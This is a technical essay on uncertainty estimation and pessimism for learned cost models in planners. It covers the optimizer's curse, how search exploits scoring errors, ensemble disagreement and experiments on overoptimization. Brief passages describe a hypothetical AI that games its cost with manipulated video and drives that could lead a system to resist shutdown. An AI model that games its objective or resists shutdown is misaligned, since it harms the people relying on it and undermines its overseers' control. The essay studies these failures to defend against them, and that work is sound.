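# Pessimism and uncertainty estimation for learned cost models on out-of-distribution plans

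## Learned cost models, planners and unfamiliar plans

A planner is a search procedure that proposes many courses of action, uses a model to predict where each would lead, scores the results and picks the plan with the best score. Control engineers have worked this way for more than half a century, mostly with handwritten equations of motion and cost formulas. Newer systems replace one or both of these with neural networks trained on data. A network that does the scoring is called a learned cost model. It takes a predicted outcome or a whole plan and returns a number, where lower is better. A reward model is the same with the sign reversed.

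A cost model only approximates the standard its designers care about, and a plan's true cost is how bad it actually is by that standard. The model's score is usually close to the true cost where training data are plentiful, but it can be badly wrong where they are sparse. A planner that always takes the lowest score tends to choose plans there whose true cost the model underestimates. Researchers have proposed training a group of cost models and treating disagreement among them as a warning. Other methods make the score pessimistic, either by adding a margin for uncertainty to the estimated cost or by training the model to err on the high side away from its data. The system can also decline to act on its own score (abstention) and hand the decision to a human or a trusted fallback (deferral). Most of these methods need an estimate of how uncertain a score is. That estimate is useful only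 if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence agrees with actual frequency, so that 95% bounds hold 95% of the time.

### The planning loop

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Yann LeCun, 2022) describes a planning loop that would suit a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. Most planners with learned parts follow a similar loop.

1. Observe. An encoder network turns camera images and other sensor readings into a compact description of the present state, s(0).
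2. Propose. The planner puts forward a sequence of actions a(0), a(1), …, a(T−1). T is the horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead.
3. Predict. A world model, which is a learned function that predicts what will follow from an action, runs the sequence forward: ŝ(t+1) = Pred(ŝ(t), a(t)), starting from s(0). Each prediction becomes the input to the next. The hat marks a predicted state as opposed to a real one.
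4. Score. The cost model ĉ scores each predicted state, and the planner adds up the scores. Many designs also add v̂(ŝ(T)), a learned estimate of the costs that will arrive after the horizon. The total is ĉ(ŝ(1)) + … + ĉ(ŝ(T)) + v̂(ŝ(T)).
5. Improve. The planner alters the sequence to bring the total down, and repeats steps 3 and 4.
6. Act. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, or the first few, and then goes back to step 1.

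LeCun adds a seventh step, in which the system stores the states and their costs for later training.

In step 5, if every network in the chain is differentiable, the planner can compute how a small change in each action would change the total cost, then adjust the actions to reduce it. If the actions are discrete or the cost changes abruptly, it can use tree search or dynamic programming. Either way, the planner's search budget is the number of candidate plans it scores or optimisation steps it takes using the cost model.

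Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control with a receding horizon. The robot takes the first step of its plan and then observes again, which lets it correct its predictions. If the world model predicted an open door and the door is shut, the next camera image will show that. New observations do much less to correct a wrong score. If the cost model wrongly rates kitchens as harmless, the robot will enter a kitchen, observe it accurately, and still rate it as harmless.

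Planning with a learned world model already works on real robots. V-JEPA 2, a Meta system from June 2025 (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*), learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Its planner moved robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, with no data from those laboratories. The researchers specified each task with an image of the goal. A single image can't specify a task like "bring the tray to the ward without endangering anyone", so the designers need another source for the cost function.

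### Where learned costs come from

A cost model can be learned from failure labels. Staff mark recorded trips as fine or as failures (such as a collision or a spilled tray), and a network learns to estimate the probability of failure from the situation. That probability, perhaps multiplied by a penalty for the failure, serves as the cost.

Cost models can also be learned from human comparisons. People say which of two outcomes, A or B, they prefer, and training adjusts the model until its costs fit their answers. A standard formula sets the probability that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + exp(ĉ(A) − ĉ(B))), where ĉ is the learned cost. Equal costs give 50%, and if A's cost is lower by 2, the probability is about 88%. Adding the same constant to every cost leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the model learns differences in cost from comparisons, but its zero point is arbitrary.

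The designers can also use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system watches demonstrations by experts and infers an objective that their behaviour appears to optimise. LeCun lists this among the ways to specify how an agent behaves.

All these methods leave similar gaps in the training data. A hospital that has always kept its robot in the main corridor has no failure records from the kitchen. Raters compare only the clips someone chose to show them. Good porters avoid wet floors, so recordings of their work contain few wet floors and give a network little evidence about whether wet floors are dangerous or merely rare.

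Chatbots and planners use learned scores at different stages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe it in *Learning Abstractions*, a language model produces many outputs, humans rate them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to favour the good ones. Usually, a reward model learns from the ratings and replaces the human raters for most of the training. The result is a policy, a direct mapping from situation to action, and the trained chatbot answers from it without using the reward model. Errors in the reward model therefore affect the chatbot through training, and testers can look for their effects in the finished policy. A planner, however, uses its cost model at every decision for as long as it runs, on plans that nobody has tested. This has the advantage that an engineer can add a prohibition or a margin for uncertainty to the score,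 and the planner will apply it to later plans without retraining.

The two uses of a learned score don't correspond exactly to chatbots and robots. Some language-model systems use a learned score when choosing an answer, by generating many candidates and having a separate network select one. LeCun regards this as a very primitive form of search. But his 2022 design allows a robot to train a fast policy on the results of its own planning, and that policy then acts without the world model or the cost.

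### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's objection

Yann LeCun wants safety to come from costs that the planner applies while choosing actions. The 2022 paper divides the cost into an intrinsic cost and a critic. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of hard-wired terms, which for a robot might cover excessive force on its body, dangerous heat or a low battery, and possibly social terms such as finding human pain unpleasant. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. LeCun holds that neither learning nor outside modification must be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent drift towards bad behaviour. He also advises against letting the rest of the system reweight its terms too freely, since they may include "safety guardrails". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints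 as an example of what the intrinsic cost covers.

By 2026 guardrails had become central to the design. LeCun's *World Models* (2026), the slides of an April lecture at Brown University, shows guardrail costs on the intermediate predicted states and a task cost on the final one. The system searches for actions that accomplish the task subject to the guardrails. For the delivery robot, the task cost might be the remaining distance to the ward, and the guardrail costs might cover speed near patients and clearance around drip stands. LeCun presents this as an alternative to training good behaviour into a language model. At Brown he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Seoul that October he said that recent security incidents with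 AI agents had mainly exposed defects in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026).

Suppose the planner minimises the task cost subject to the condition that a guardrail cost g(ŝ(t)) stays below a limit at every step. The planner then cannot choose a plan that breaks the condition, and to that extent the system is safe by construction. But the condition applies to predicted states, as g scores them. If the world model predicts a dry floor and the floor is wet, or if g gives wet floors a low score, the robot can satisfy every guardrail and still hurt someone. The weighted sum in the 2022 paper guarantees even less, because a large enough reduction in task cost can outweigh a guardrail term. In an interview reported by 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, LeCun accepted that designers may get the cost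 function wrong and that the world model may predict badly, but maintained that engineers can debug and verify such failures.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on what to put into modules like the intrinsic cost, has replied that the 2022 paper makes no progress on the alignment problem. He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone first solves the hard technical problem of exactly what to write in the intrinsic cost module so that there is strong reason to expect good behaviour. He complains that the paper has only a few phrases on this problem. He also argues that some of the terms it mentions, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, would work against human control, because a capable system could satisfy them better by gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

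Byrnes worries more about the cost terms that are supposed to make the system kind. No sensor measures joy in a nearby human, so he guesses that the designers would have people label video frames, train a network on the labels, freeze it and install it as a "hard-wired" cost. That network will then get scenes unlike anything in its training frames. The critic separately has the same problem, because it has to judge plans for things that have never happened. And because the system searches for plans with low cost, it is in effect also searching for inputs on which either network's output is anomalously low. In one of Byrnes's illustrations, the AI gets a low cost from films of happy people, begins making its own, and finds that certain manipulated textures lower the cost further. The intrinsic cost could take the world model's internal variables as input instead of raw video, but then somebody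 would have to label those variables, and their meaning may be obscure.

The disagreement is about whether engineers can find and repair the faults in time. Byrnes doubts that they could patch a failure even if they could reproduce it. LeCun's confidence seems reasonable for guardrails that a formula and a reliable sensor can express, such as a cap on speed or contact force, but much less reasonable for those that require a learned judgement about people. Freezing a learned cost model stops it from drifting but leaves its existing gaps in place. One natural response to Byrnes, which he anticipates, is to add a penalty that keeps the planner near familiar situations. Pessimistic scoring and conservative training are attempts to make such a penalty work.

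### What the cost model does not know

An out-of-distribution plan is one whose predicted situations are unlike those in the cost model's training data. Researchers have no single agreed measure of "unlike". One may use the distance between states in a network's internal representation, another an estimate of how probable the state was under the training data, and the two measures can rank plans differently. A situation can also be out of distribution for the cost model but not for the world model, because the two may have different training data. For example, if the world model learned from a million hours of video and the cost model from labels on a few hundred trips, kitchens may be common in the world model's data and absent from the cost model's.

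Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not remove. If the hospital sent its robot through the kitchen a hundred times and labelled the trips, the cost model could learn the average cost of such a trip, but it still couldn't predict whether a cook will step backwards with a hot pan on the next one. LeCun (2022) instead uses "epistemic" for incomplete information about the present state and lists limited training data as a separate problem.

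Epistemic uncertainty can be a reason to try an action rather than avoid it. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that a system unsure of an action's outcome should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. This is good advice in a laboratory, but a pessimistic planner on a hospital ward tends to avoid actions whose outcomes it is unsure of.

A plan's score can go wrong in its predicted outcome, in the cost of that outcome, or in the estimate of what happens after the horizon. Write c for the true cost of a state and v for the true cost of everything after the horizon, with hats for the learned versions as before. Leaving randomness aside, the score minus the true cost is exactly the sum of these terms:

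- Outcome error: the sum over the steps of c(ŝ(t)) − c(s(t)), plus v(ŝ(T)) − v(s(T)). The world model predicted the wrong states.
- Cost error: the sum over the steps of ĉ(ŝ(t)) − c(ŝ(t)). The cost model misjudged the states it received.
- Long-run value error: v̂(ŝ(T)) − v(ŝ(T)). The estimate of later costs was off.

A negative total means that the plan's estimated cost is too low. Suppose the robot goes through the kitchen. If the world model failed to predict the cook, that is an outcome error. If it predicted the cook but the cost model assigned almost no cost to a near miss, that is a cost error. If the next ten seconds go as predicted but the robot then gets stuck behind a fire door with a patient's insulin, the error is in the estimate of later costs. More video would help the world model predict the cook but would not correct the cost assigned to the near miss. Errors can also spread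 from one term to another. LeCun trains the critic on stored states to predict the intrinsic cost at a later time, so a critic that fits its target perfectly will reproduce any error in the intrinsic cost.

Outcome errors depend on how the world model's training data was collected, as well as on how much there was. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that the LeJEPA training method recovers the underlying variables of a world, up to a rotation, if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and change in a certain simple way. They then trained it on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When joint angles were drawn at random to fit the theory, a linear map from the true angles accounted for 95% of the variance in the learned representation. With pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes of goal-directed movement, it never accounted for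 more than 50%. When the frames were adjacent, the representation captured one joint fairly well and the other not at all. Plans made in that representation took longer paths to the goal. The goal-directed data broke several of the theory's assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show which violations caused the worse results. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points to the Gaussian assumption and proposes a variant of the method with its own guarantees.

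A working robot's logs record goal-directed behavior almost by definition, whereas Klindt and colleagues suggest exploration that resembles a random walk. Such exploration is easy to arrange for a simulated arm but hard in a hospital. Even if the representation recovered the true variables perfectly, the cost would still have to be learned. Under Klindt and colleagues' planning theorem, planning in the learned representation gives the same plan as planning in the true variables if the cost stays the same when the variables rotate. A penalty for entering one particular room does not meet this condition, so the designers would have to fit it to the learned representation separately.

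### The delivery robot's three plans

Suppose the hospital robot has an ensemble of four separately trained cost models. Ensemble disagreement is the spread of their scores for one plan. A shared error is one that all four models make together, so it causes no disagreement. The robot has three ways to reach the ward, and the invented figures below give each model's score for each plan, with lower scores better. The planner has access to these scores but not to the true cost.

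| Plan | Route | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The usual corridor | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B | Through a kitchen absent from the training data | 2 | 14 | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| C | Over a wet floor, which no training data showed | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 40 |

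## Why search finds the plans that are scored wrongly

Averaged over the four models, plans A, B and C score 10, 7 and 6. A planner that minimises the average sends the robot over the wet floor, at a true cost of 40. With Model 1 alone, it chooses the kitchen, at a true cost of 30. It rejects the corridor both times, although the corridor is the best plan and the only one that the models score about right. These models are badly wrong about two of the three plans, but search misleads even when a cost model does not tend to err in either direction.

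### The optimizer's curse

An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many estimates of the same plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a decision maker always picks the option with the best estimate, that option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their examples were business decisions, such as how to develop an oil field, but the argument applies to any planner.

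Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which goes as follows for costs. Write c(i) for the true cost of plan i and ĉ(i) for its score. Let s be the plan with the lowest score and b the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

ĉ(s) − c(s) ≤ ĉ(s) − c(b) ≤ ĉ(b) − c(b).

The first inequality holds because no plan has a lower true cost than b, and the second because no plan has a lower score than s. The true costs alone determine b, so its error, on the right, is an ordinary unbiased error with an average of zero. The chosen plan's error, on the left, therefore averages zero or less, and strictly less than zero if errors ever push another plan's score below b's.

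The size of the effect depends on how many plans the planner scores. Suppose every plan truly costs 10, and each score has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2. The planner has nothing to gain from searching, since all the plans are equally good, but the winning score keeps falling:

| Plans scored | Average lowest score | Average underestimate | Upper bound (derived below) |
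|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The bias is largest when the plans' true costs are equal. When one plan is clearly the best, the planner usually finds it, and its score is closer to its true cost. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values, but a mistake in their program made the optimizer's curse seem to fade too quickly as the spacing grew. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that when neighbouring options are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, the choice is right 92% of the time and the disappointment is 0.21, four times the figure first printed.

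Errors that affect all plans equally don't change which plan is chosen. A cost model that scores every plan 3 too low underestimates the costs but still ranks the plans correctly. Smith and Winkler therefore expect the optimizer's curse to be weaker when the errors of different options are positively correlated. An error shared by the models in an ensemble is different, because it may affect some plans more than others. It can easily change which plan is chosen, as the wet floor example shows.

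### How the error grows with the search budget

The underestimates in the table grow more and more slowly, and a general bound explains why. Let u(k) = c(k) − ĉ(k) be the amount by which the score of plan k falls short of its true cost. The errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ if the average of exp(λu(k)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ. Roughly, large errors are then no more common than under a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The proof for K such plans takes three steps, where E denotes an average and log the natural logarithm.

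1. For any positive λ, Jensen's inequality gives λ·E[max u] ≤ log E[exp(λ·max u)].
2. The exponential of the largest term is at most the sum of all K exponentials. The right-hand side is therefore at most log K + λ²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by λ gives E[max u] ≤ (log K)/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2 log K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log K).

The chosen plan's underestimate cannot exceed the largest underestimate among the K candidates, so σ√(2 log K) bounds it too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for language-model judges that pick the best of K answers, and only the sign differs for a planner. The paper also shows that the chosen answer's true quality is, on average, at most 2σ√(2 log K) below that of the best available answer. Neither result requires the errors of different candidates to be independent. If they are independent and Gaussian,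 the largest error approaches the bound as K grows, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

The bound grows slowly, since doubling it requires raising the number of plans searched to the fourth power, for instance from 10 to 10,000. But it assumes that a single σ covers every candidate. When the search is adaptive, meaning that earlier scores influence which plans the planner tries next, Afrin and Shihab's bound also requires each new candidate's error to meet the sub-Gaussian condition given all the plans and scores so far. A planner that moves towards low scores will break this condition if low scores cluster where the model is wrong.

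The second step of the proof fails if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large mistakes are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose the chance of an underestimate larger than t shrinks only like 1/t³. The average of exp(λu) is then infinite for every positive λ, and the largest of K independent errors grows in proportion to the cube root of K. Ten times as much search therefore multiplies the largest error by about 2.2, whereas going from 1,000 plans to 10,000 in the Gaussian table raises the underestimate by less than a fifth. If one plan in 10,000 has a disastrously low score, a person who checks a hundred plans at random will probably find no such plan, but a planner that scores 10,000 has a 63% chance of encountering at least one.

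Some cost models have bounded errors. If the cost is a failure probability times a fixed penalty, for example, no score is off by more than the penalty. For errors with variance v and maximum size m, Afrin and Shihab show that the chosen candidate's overstatement stays below √(2v log(K/δ)) + (m/3)·log(K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, setting aside any offset common to all candidates. The second term is there because the shape of the tail is unknown. For a guardrail with a large penalty, m is large and that term can dominate.

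### When more search makes the chosen plan worse

Search can still find better plans. If the true costs also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 around 10, and the errors stay as before, the lowest of 1,000 scores averages about 0.8, and the plan with that score has an average true cost of about 5.4. Only half of the apparent gain is real. In this simple model, more search always lowers the average true cost of the chosen plan, but it also makes the score more misleading.

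The problem is worse if the model's errors are larger for unfamiliar plans. Suppose 1,000 plans all truly cost 10, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 for the 990 familiar plans and 6 for the ten unfamiliar ones. One of those ten has the lowest score about 97% of the time, even though the model does not score them lower on average. This happens because the planner takes the lowest score and the unfamiliar plans' scores vary most. If unfamiliar plans also tend to be truly worse, as the kitchen and the wet floor are, a larger search budget raises the true cost of the plan that the robot carries out.

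Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a reversal in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as the standard of quality and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised a language model's answers harder against a small reward model, the scores the large one gave those answers first rose and then fell.

### Shift that search produces

Distribution shift usually comes from a change in the world, such as a hospital opening a carpeted wing and nurses starting to send the robot there. The cost model may misjudge carpets badly, too high in some places and too low in others, but its errors don't affect where the nurses send the robot. They do affect the route when the planner chooses it. In the example with ten unfamiliar plans, the average error is zero if the plan is chosen at random, but if the planner picks the lowest-scoring plan, the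 model underestimates its cost by about 9.2 on average.

An engineer who measures the cost model's accuracy on randomly chosen plans, even unfamiliar ones, learns little about its accuracy on the plans the search selects. This is also why confidence bounds can fail on the selected plans.

*Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) draws a similar distinction. A system that imitates human drivers drifts into situations that its training recordings don't cover. A system optimised through a learned world model has a further problem, because the model's predictions outside its data are arbitrary and some will be wrongly favourable. The paper adds that this problem tends to correct itself if the system keeps acting and learning, since it will visit the situations its model is too optimistic about. The problem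 persists if the system learns only from a fixed set of recordings. On a hospital ward, designers can't count on self-correction, because the system might spill a tray or injure a patient before it learns.

### Sampling plans or following gradients

The bound above applies to the simplest planner, which draws K plans at random, scores them all and keeps the best. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) calls this random shooting and names the cross-entropy method as the other traditional sampling approach. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of action sequences, keeps the best few, draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats. Gradient-based planners instead use the gradient of the score to adjust all the actions at once. Some planners alternate between sampling and gradient steps.

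Gradients are much better than random steps at finding small coordinated changes. A plan with 50 steps and two controls per step has 100 numbers to adjust. Suppose a short step straight down the gradient lowers the score by 1. A random step of the same length typically changes it by about 0.1 up or down, and even the best of 10,000 random steps lowers it by just under 0.4. The slope reflects both the true cost and the model's error, and the gradient follows both. Byrnes's example of textures that lower an AI's cost without making anyone happier involves inputs of this sort.

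In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared gradient-based planning with the cross-entropy method on the same learned world model. The planner's cost was the distance between the predicted final state and a goal image, measured in the internal representation of a fixed vision network. After planning, they ran the chosen actions in a simulator and computed the same distance for the resulting state. The difference between the two distances shows how much better the plan looked than it was. On 50 unseen trajectories in a simulated maze, this gap grew during gradient-based planning, because the predicted distance fell while the real one hardly improved. With the cross-entropy method there was practically no gap.

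They then tried two ways of repairing the model. The first ran the planner's plans in the simulator and trained the world model on the results. The second, adversarial training, needed no simulator. It slightly changed recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, and trained the model to predict correctly despite the changes. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in the maze, in a second navigation task called Wall, and in PushT, where the system must push an object into place.

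| Planner and world model | Maze | Wall | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, original model | 68 | 80 | 76 |
| Gradients, model retrained on the planner's own trajectories | 88 | 80 | 76 |
| Gradients, adversarially trained model | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Cross-entropy method, original model | 92 | 82 | 92 |

Henaff and colleagues expected retraining on the planner's own trajectories to correct the problem. In this experiment, retraining helped in the maze but not in the other two tasks, and it did not shrink the gap between model and simulator. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not necessarily the cause. Their evidence points to a rough score function, with many false minima where gradient descent over the actions can settle. Adversarial training smoothed out these minima.

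A weak search can miss good plans for the same reason it misses the most overrated ones, so the cross-entropy result doesn't prove that sampling is safe. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a perfect model, in which only one of the ten possible actions at each step avoids a dead end. A thousand random plans include the right three-step sequence with probability 0.63, but for a ten-step sequence the probability is about one in ten million. Agrawal and colleagues saw something similar when they planned human body movements with 48 controls, where sampling did worse than gradients at the longest horizon. Engineers can respond by giving the sampler a larger budget, but that also gives it more chances to find a plan whose score is wrong.

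### Highway driving, 2019

The 2019 experiment by Henaff and colleagues is one of the clearest demonstrations of what optimisation against a learned model can do. They used camera recordings of 45 minutes of dense traffic on Interstate 80, which provided 5,596 car trajectories and about two million state transitions. They trained a world model on 80% of the trajectories. The model took an image of the lanes and cars around one vehicle, that vehicle's position and speed, and an action (acceleration or braking, plus steering), and predicted the next state.

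The researchers then trained a policy network against this model. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy chose an action, the model predicted the result, and the process repeated for several steps. A handwritten cost C penalised closeness to other cars and overlap with lane markings. Because every part was differentiable, the researchers could use gradient descent to adjust the policy's weights and reduce the total cost. The finished policy did no planning at run time, but the gradient descent during training was itself a search, and it could exploit the model's errors just as a planner's search can.

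One version minimised C alone. Another minimised C + λU at every predicted step, where U was an uncertainty cost and λ its weight. They computed U with dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's hidden units. They gave the world model the same state and action several times with different units switched off, calculated the variance of each number in the predicted next state, and summed the variances. Where training data are plentiful, the network learns to make similar predictions whichever units are off. Elsewhere its predictions can differ more, so a large variance suggests an unfamiliar situation. The method works like an ensemble but requires training only one network. The world model also had a random input that represented unpredictable events, such as another driver's lane change. They held this input fixed while varying the dropout, so that U measured mainly epistemic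 uncertainty.

In the test, a policy drove one car among recorded cars that followed their original paths and did not react to it. The policy succeeded if its car reached the end of the road segment without hitting anything or leaving the road.

| Training objective | Predicted cost | Uncertainty U | Mean distance (m) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 14.9 | 0% |
| Cost plus uncertainty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 | 73.5% |

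The world model predicted less than half as much cost for the first policy as for the other. In the test, the first policy crashed or left the road every time, after about 15 metres on average. Optimising it against the model had made it worse than a car that simply kept its speed and direction, which succeeded 16.2% of the time.

The fall in U from 1081 to 0.4 is weak evidence by itself, because the second policy was trained to reduce U. The rise in success is much stronger evidence. The researchers also ran both objectives with a simpler world model that had no random input, so that only the uncertainty cost differed, and success still rose from 0% to 69.1%. The recorded human drivers, who by construction never collided, count as 100%. The experiment concerns outcome errors, because C was a fixed formula. With a learned cost, the policy would have had a second set of errors to exploit.

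### Search at run time, 2026

Chang and colleagues later studied systems that plan while acting. They took MR.Q, a reinforcement-learning method whose policy normally acts without search, and added a sampling planner that looks three steps ahead. A learned value function, which estimates all later rewards, scored the end of each plan. On the Gym group of simulated locomotion tasks, the average score fell from 1.46 to 0.67. The same planner generally helped TD-MPC2, a similar method, on another group of tasks. The two methods' world models were about equally accurate, so errors in predicting outcomes couldn't explain the difference.

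Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to errors in long-run value estimates. Once the planner chooses the actions, the system collects data on the planner's behaviour, but the value function still learns by evaluating actions that the policy would have taken. Because those actions are now missing from the data, their estimated values drift upwards. In nearly every Gym and DeepMind Control Suite task they examined, adding the planner led the value function to overestimate rewards, and the planner improved the score only in the task with the least overestimation. This evidence is correlational, but they also tested a correction. When they trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, along with some smaller changes, the Gym score rose to 1.54. With two value functions instead of ten, it fell by 0.63. Even without any correction, adding the planner raised the score from 0.31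 to 0.38 on humanoid tasks that involve hands.

Evers, Meo and colleagues test exploitation more directly in *Efficient TDMPC* (2026). Their system, EfficientTDMPC, has four dynamics heads (separately initialised networks that each predict the next state) and two value heads. From 512 stored states per task, they planned three-step action sequences with two planners. One maximised the estimate from a single dynamics head and a single value head, and the other maximised the average over all combinations of heads. They then scored every plan by both estimates and by running its three actions in the simulator, and expressed each result as the predicted advantage over the action that the system's policy would have taken. Evers's thesis, *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), names the four tasks, in which simulated bodies had to reach for a target, walk on four legs, stand as a dog and walk as a humanoid.

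The plans optimised against single heads received very high scores from those heads. In the simulator they did much worse than those scores predicted, and often worse than the policy's own action, which the planner had started from. Plans optimised against the average had a smaller predicted advantage, but it was closer to the simulator's result. The planner drew only 64 samples in each of six rounds, so exploiting a single head evidently doesn't take much search.

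Averaging helps because a plan needs high scores from several heads, so an error made by only one of them counts for less. In a separate experiment, Evers and colleagues added two, four or eight dynamics heads to an earlier planner, which improved a combined measure of learning speed and final performance by 10%, 22% and 33% respectively. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the heads make, and the exploitation test would miss some of these errors. The simulator supplied only the first three steps of each plan's score, and the learned value heads estimated the rest. If both value heads overestimate the state in which a plan ends, the "real" score is also too high.

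## What ensemble disagreement measures and what it misses

The obvious way to use the hospital robot's four cost models is to compute the mean and standard deviation of their scores for each plan. For plan B, the scores differ from their mean by −5, 7, −2 and 0, so the standard deviation is √(78/4), or about 4.42.

| Plan | Mean score | Standard deviation | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (corridor) | 10 | 0.71 | 10 |
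| B (kitchen) | 7 | 4.42 | 30 |
| C (wet floor) | 6 | 0.71 | 40 |

The spread for the kitchen is six times the spread for the corridor, which gives an engineer good reason to distrust the kitchen's score. But the wet floor has the same spread as the corridor, although its mean score is 34 too low. The spread is also a poor guide to the size of the kitchen's error. The kitchen's mean score is 23 too low, more than five standard deviations, because every model scores it too low.

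### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is useful only if its members differ. The easiest way to make them differ is to train the same network several times with different random seeds, which changes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Engineers can also train each member on a different random sample of the labelled trips. Many cost models start from a network already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining), which engineers then adjust with a much smaller set of labels (fine-tuning). The members of an ensemble can then also start from different pretrained networks, but this takes much more computation, since pretraining accounts for most of the total.

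At the other extreme, the members can share nearly all their parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models built on one shared language model, Gemma-2B, with 20,480 trainable parameters between them. The ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes, while ten separate copies would need about 90. But if the shared network represents a wet floor and a dry one identically, each of the ten models will give both floors the same score.

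Models should agree where data are plentiful, because training pushes them all towards the same labels. Elsewhere, their scores can depend on chance details of training. Suppose a cost model is a weighted sum of features, one of which measures steam in the air, and no training trip had any steam. Gradient descent changes a weight only if its feature affected the score of some training example, so each model keeps the random steam weight it started with. This makes no difference in a corridor without steam, but in a steamy kitchen each model adds a different arbitrary amount to its score.

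Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the general formula for linear models with more weights than training examples. If gradient descent fits noiseless examples exactly, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for a new input x is α²‖Px‖². Here α is the standard deviation of the random initial weights, and Px is the part of x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. The spread therefore grows as x departs from the training data, as it should. But doubling α also doubles the standard deviation of the predictions, even though the training data haven't changed. If the true weights came from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance would be τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble would be right only if α equaled τ. In this simple case, the spread would still rank plans correctly by uncertainty, since it is wrong by the same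 factor for all of them, but an engineer couldn't read it as an amount of cost.

The formula also suggests how the models can agree about plan C. A situation can be new to the robot without being new in any feature that its cost models use. If those features have the same values for a wet floor as for a polished one, Px is close to zero and the models agree.

Young also points out that, contrary to the usual account, more data of the same kind may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. In Young's main example, all the training data come from one region, and the labels there carry no information about a second region. Adding more of these labels doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the second region, but a single label from the second region removes it completely. Likewise, training the robot's cost models on another hundred thousand corridor trips might not reduce their uncertainty about kitchens.

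### Shared and individual errors

Afrin and Shihab put the difference between the kitchen and the wet floor into a formula. Let e(j) be the error of model j on some plan, meaning its score minus the true cost. Split it into a part s that all J models share and a part u(j) that belongs to model j alone, so that e(j) = s + u(j). Assume that both parts average zero over the candidate plans, that they are all independent of one another, and that the individual parts have equal variance. Then

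- the variance of the mean score's error is Var(s) + Var(u)/J, and
- the expected variance of the J scores around their mean is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J.

Adding models to the ensemble shrinks the individual part of the mean's error but not the shared part, s. Disagreement does not reflect s, because s adds the same amount to every model's score and subtracting the mean removes it.

If each model's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the first formula gives the mean's error a variance of σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J). This equals σ² divided by J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), which is called the effective number of members. It is the number of fully independent models whose average would be equally accurate. Four models with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 4/2.5 = 1.6. Adding more models at the same correlation never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which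 is 2 in this example.

The next table applies the formulas to four models whose errors each have a standard deviation of 2.

| Correlation ρ | Effective members | Typical error of the mean | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

An engineer who compared these four ensembles by how well their members agreed would put most trust in the worst one.

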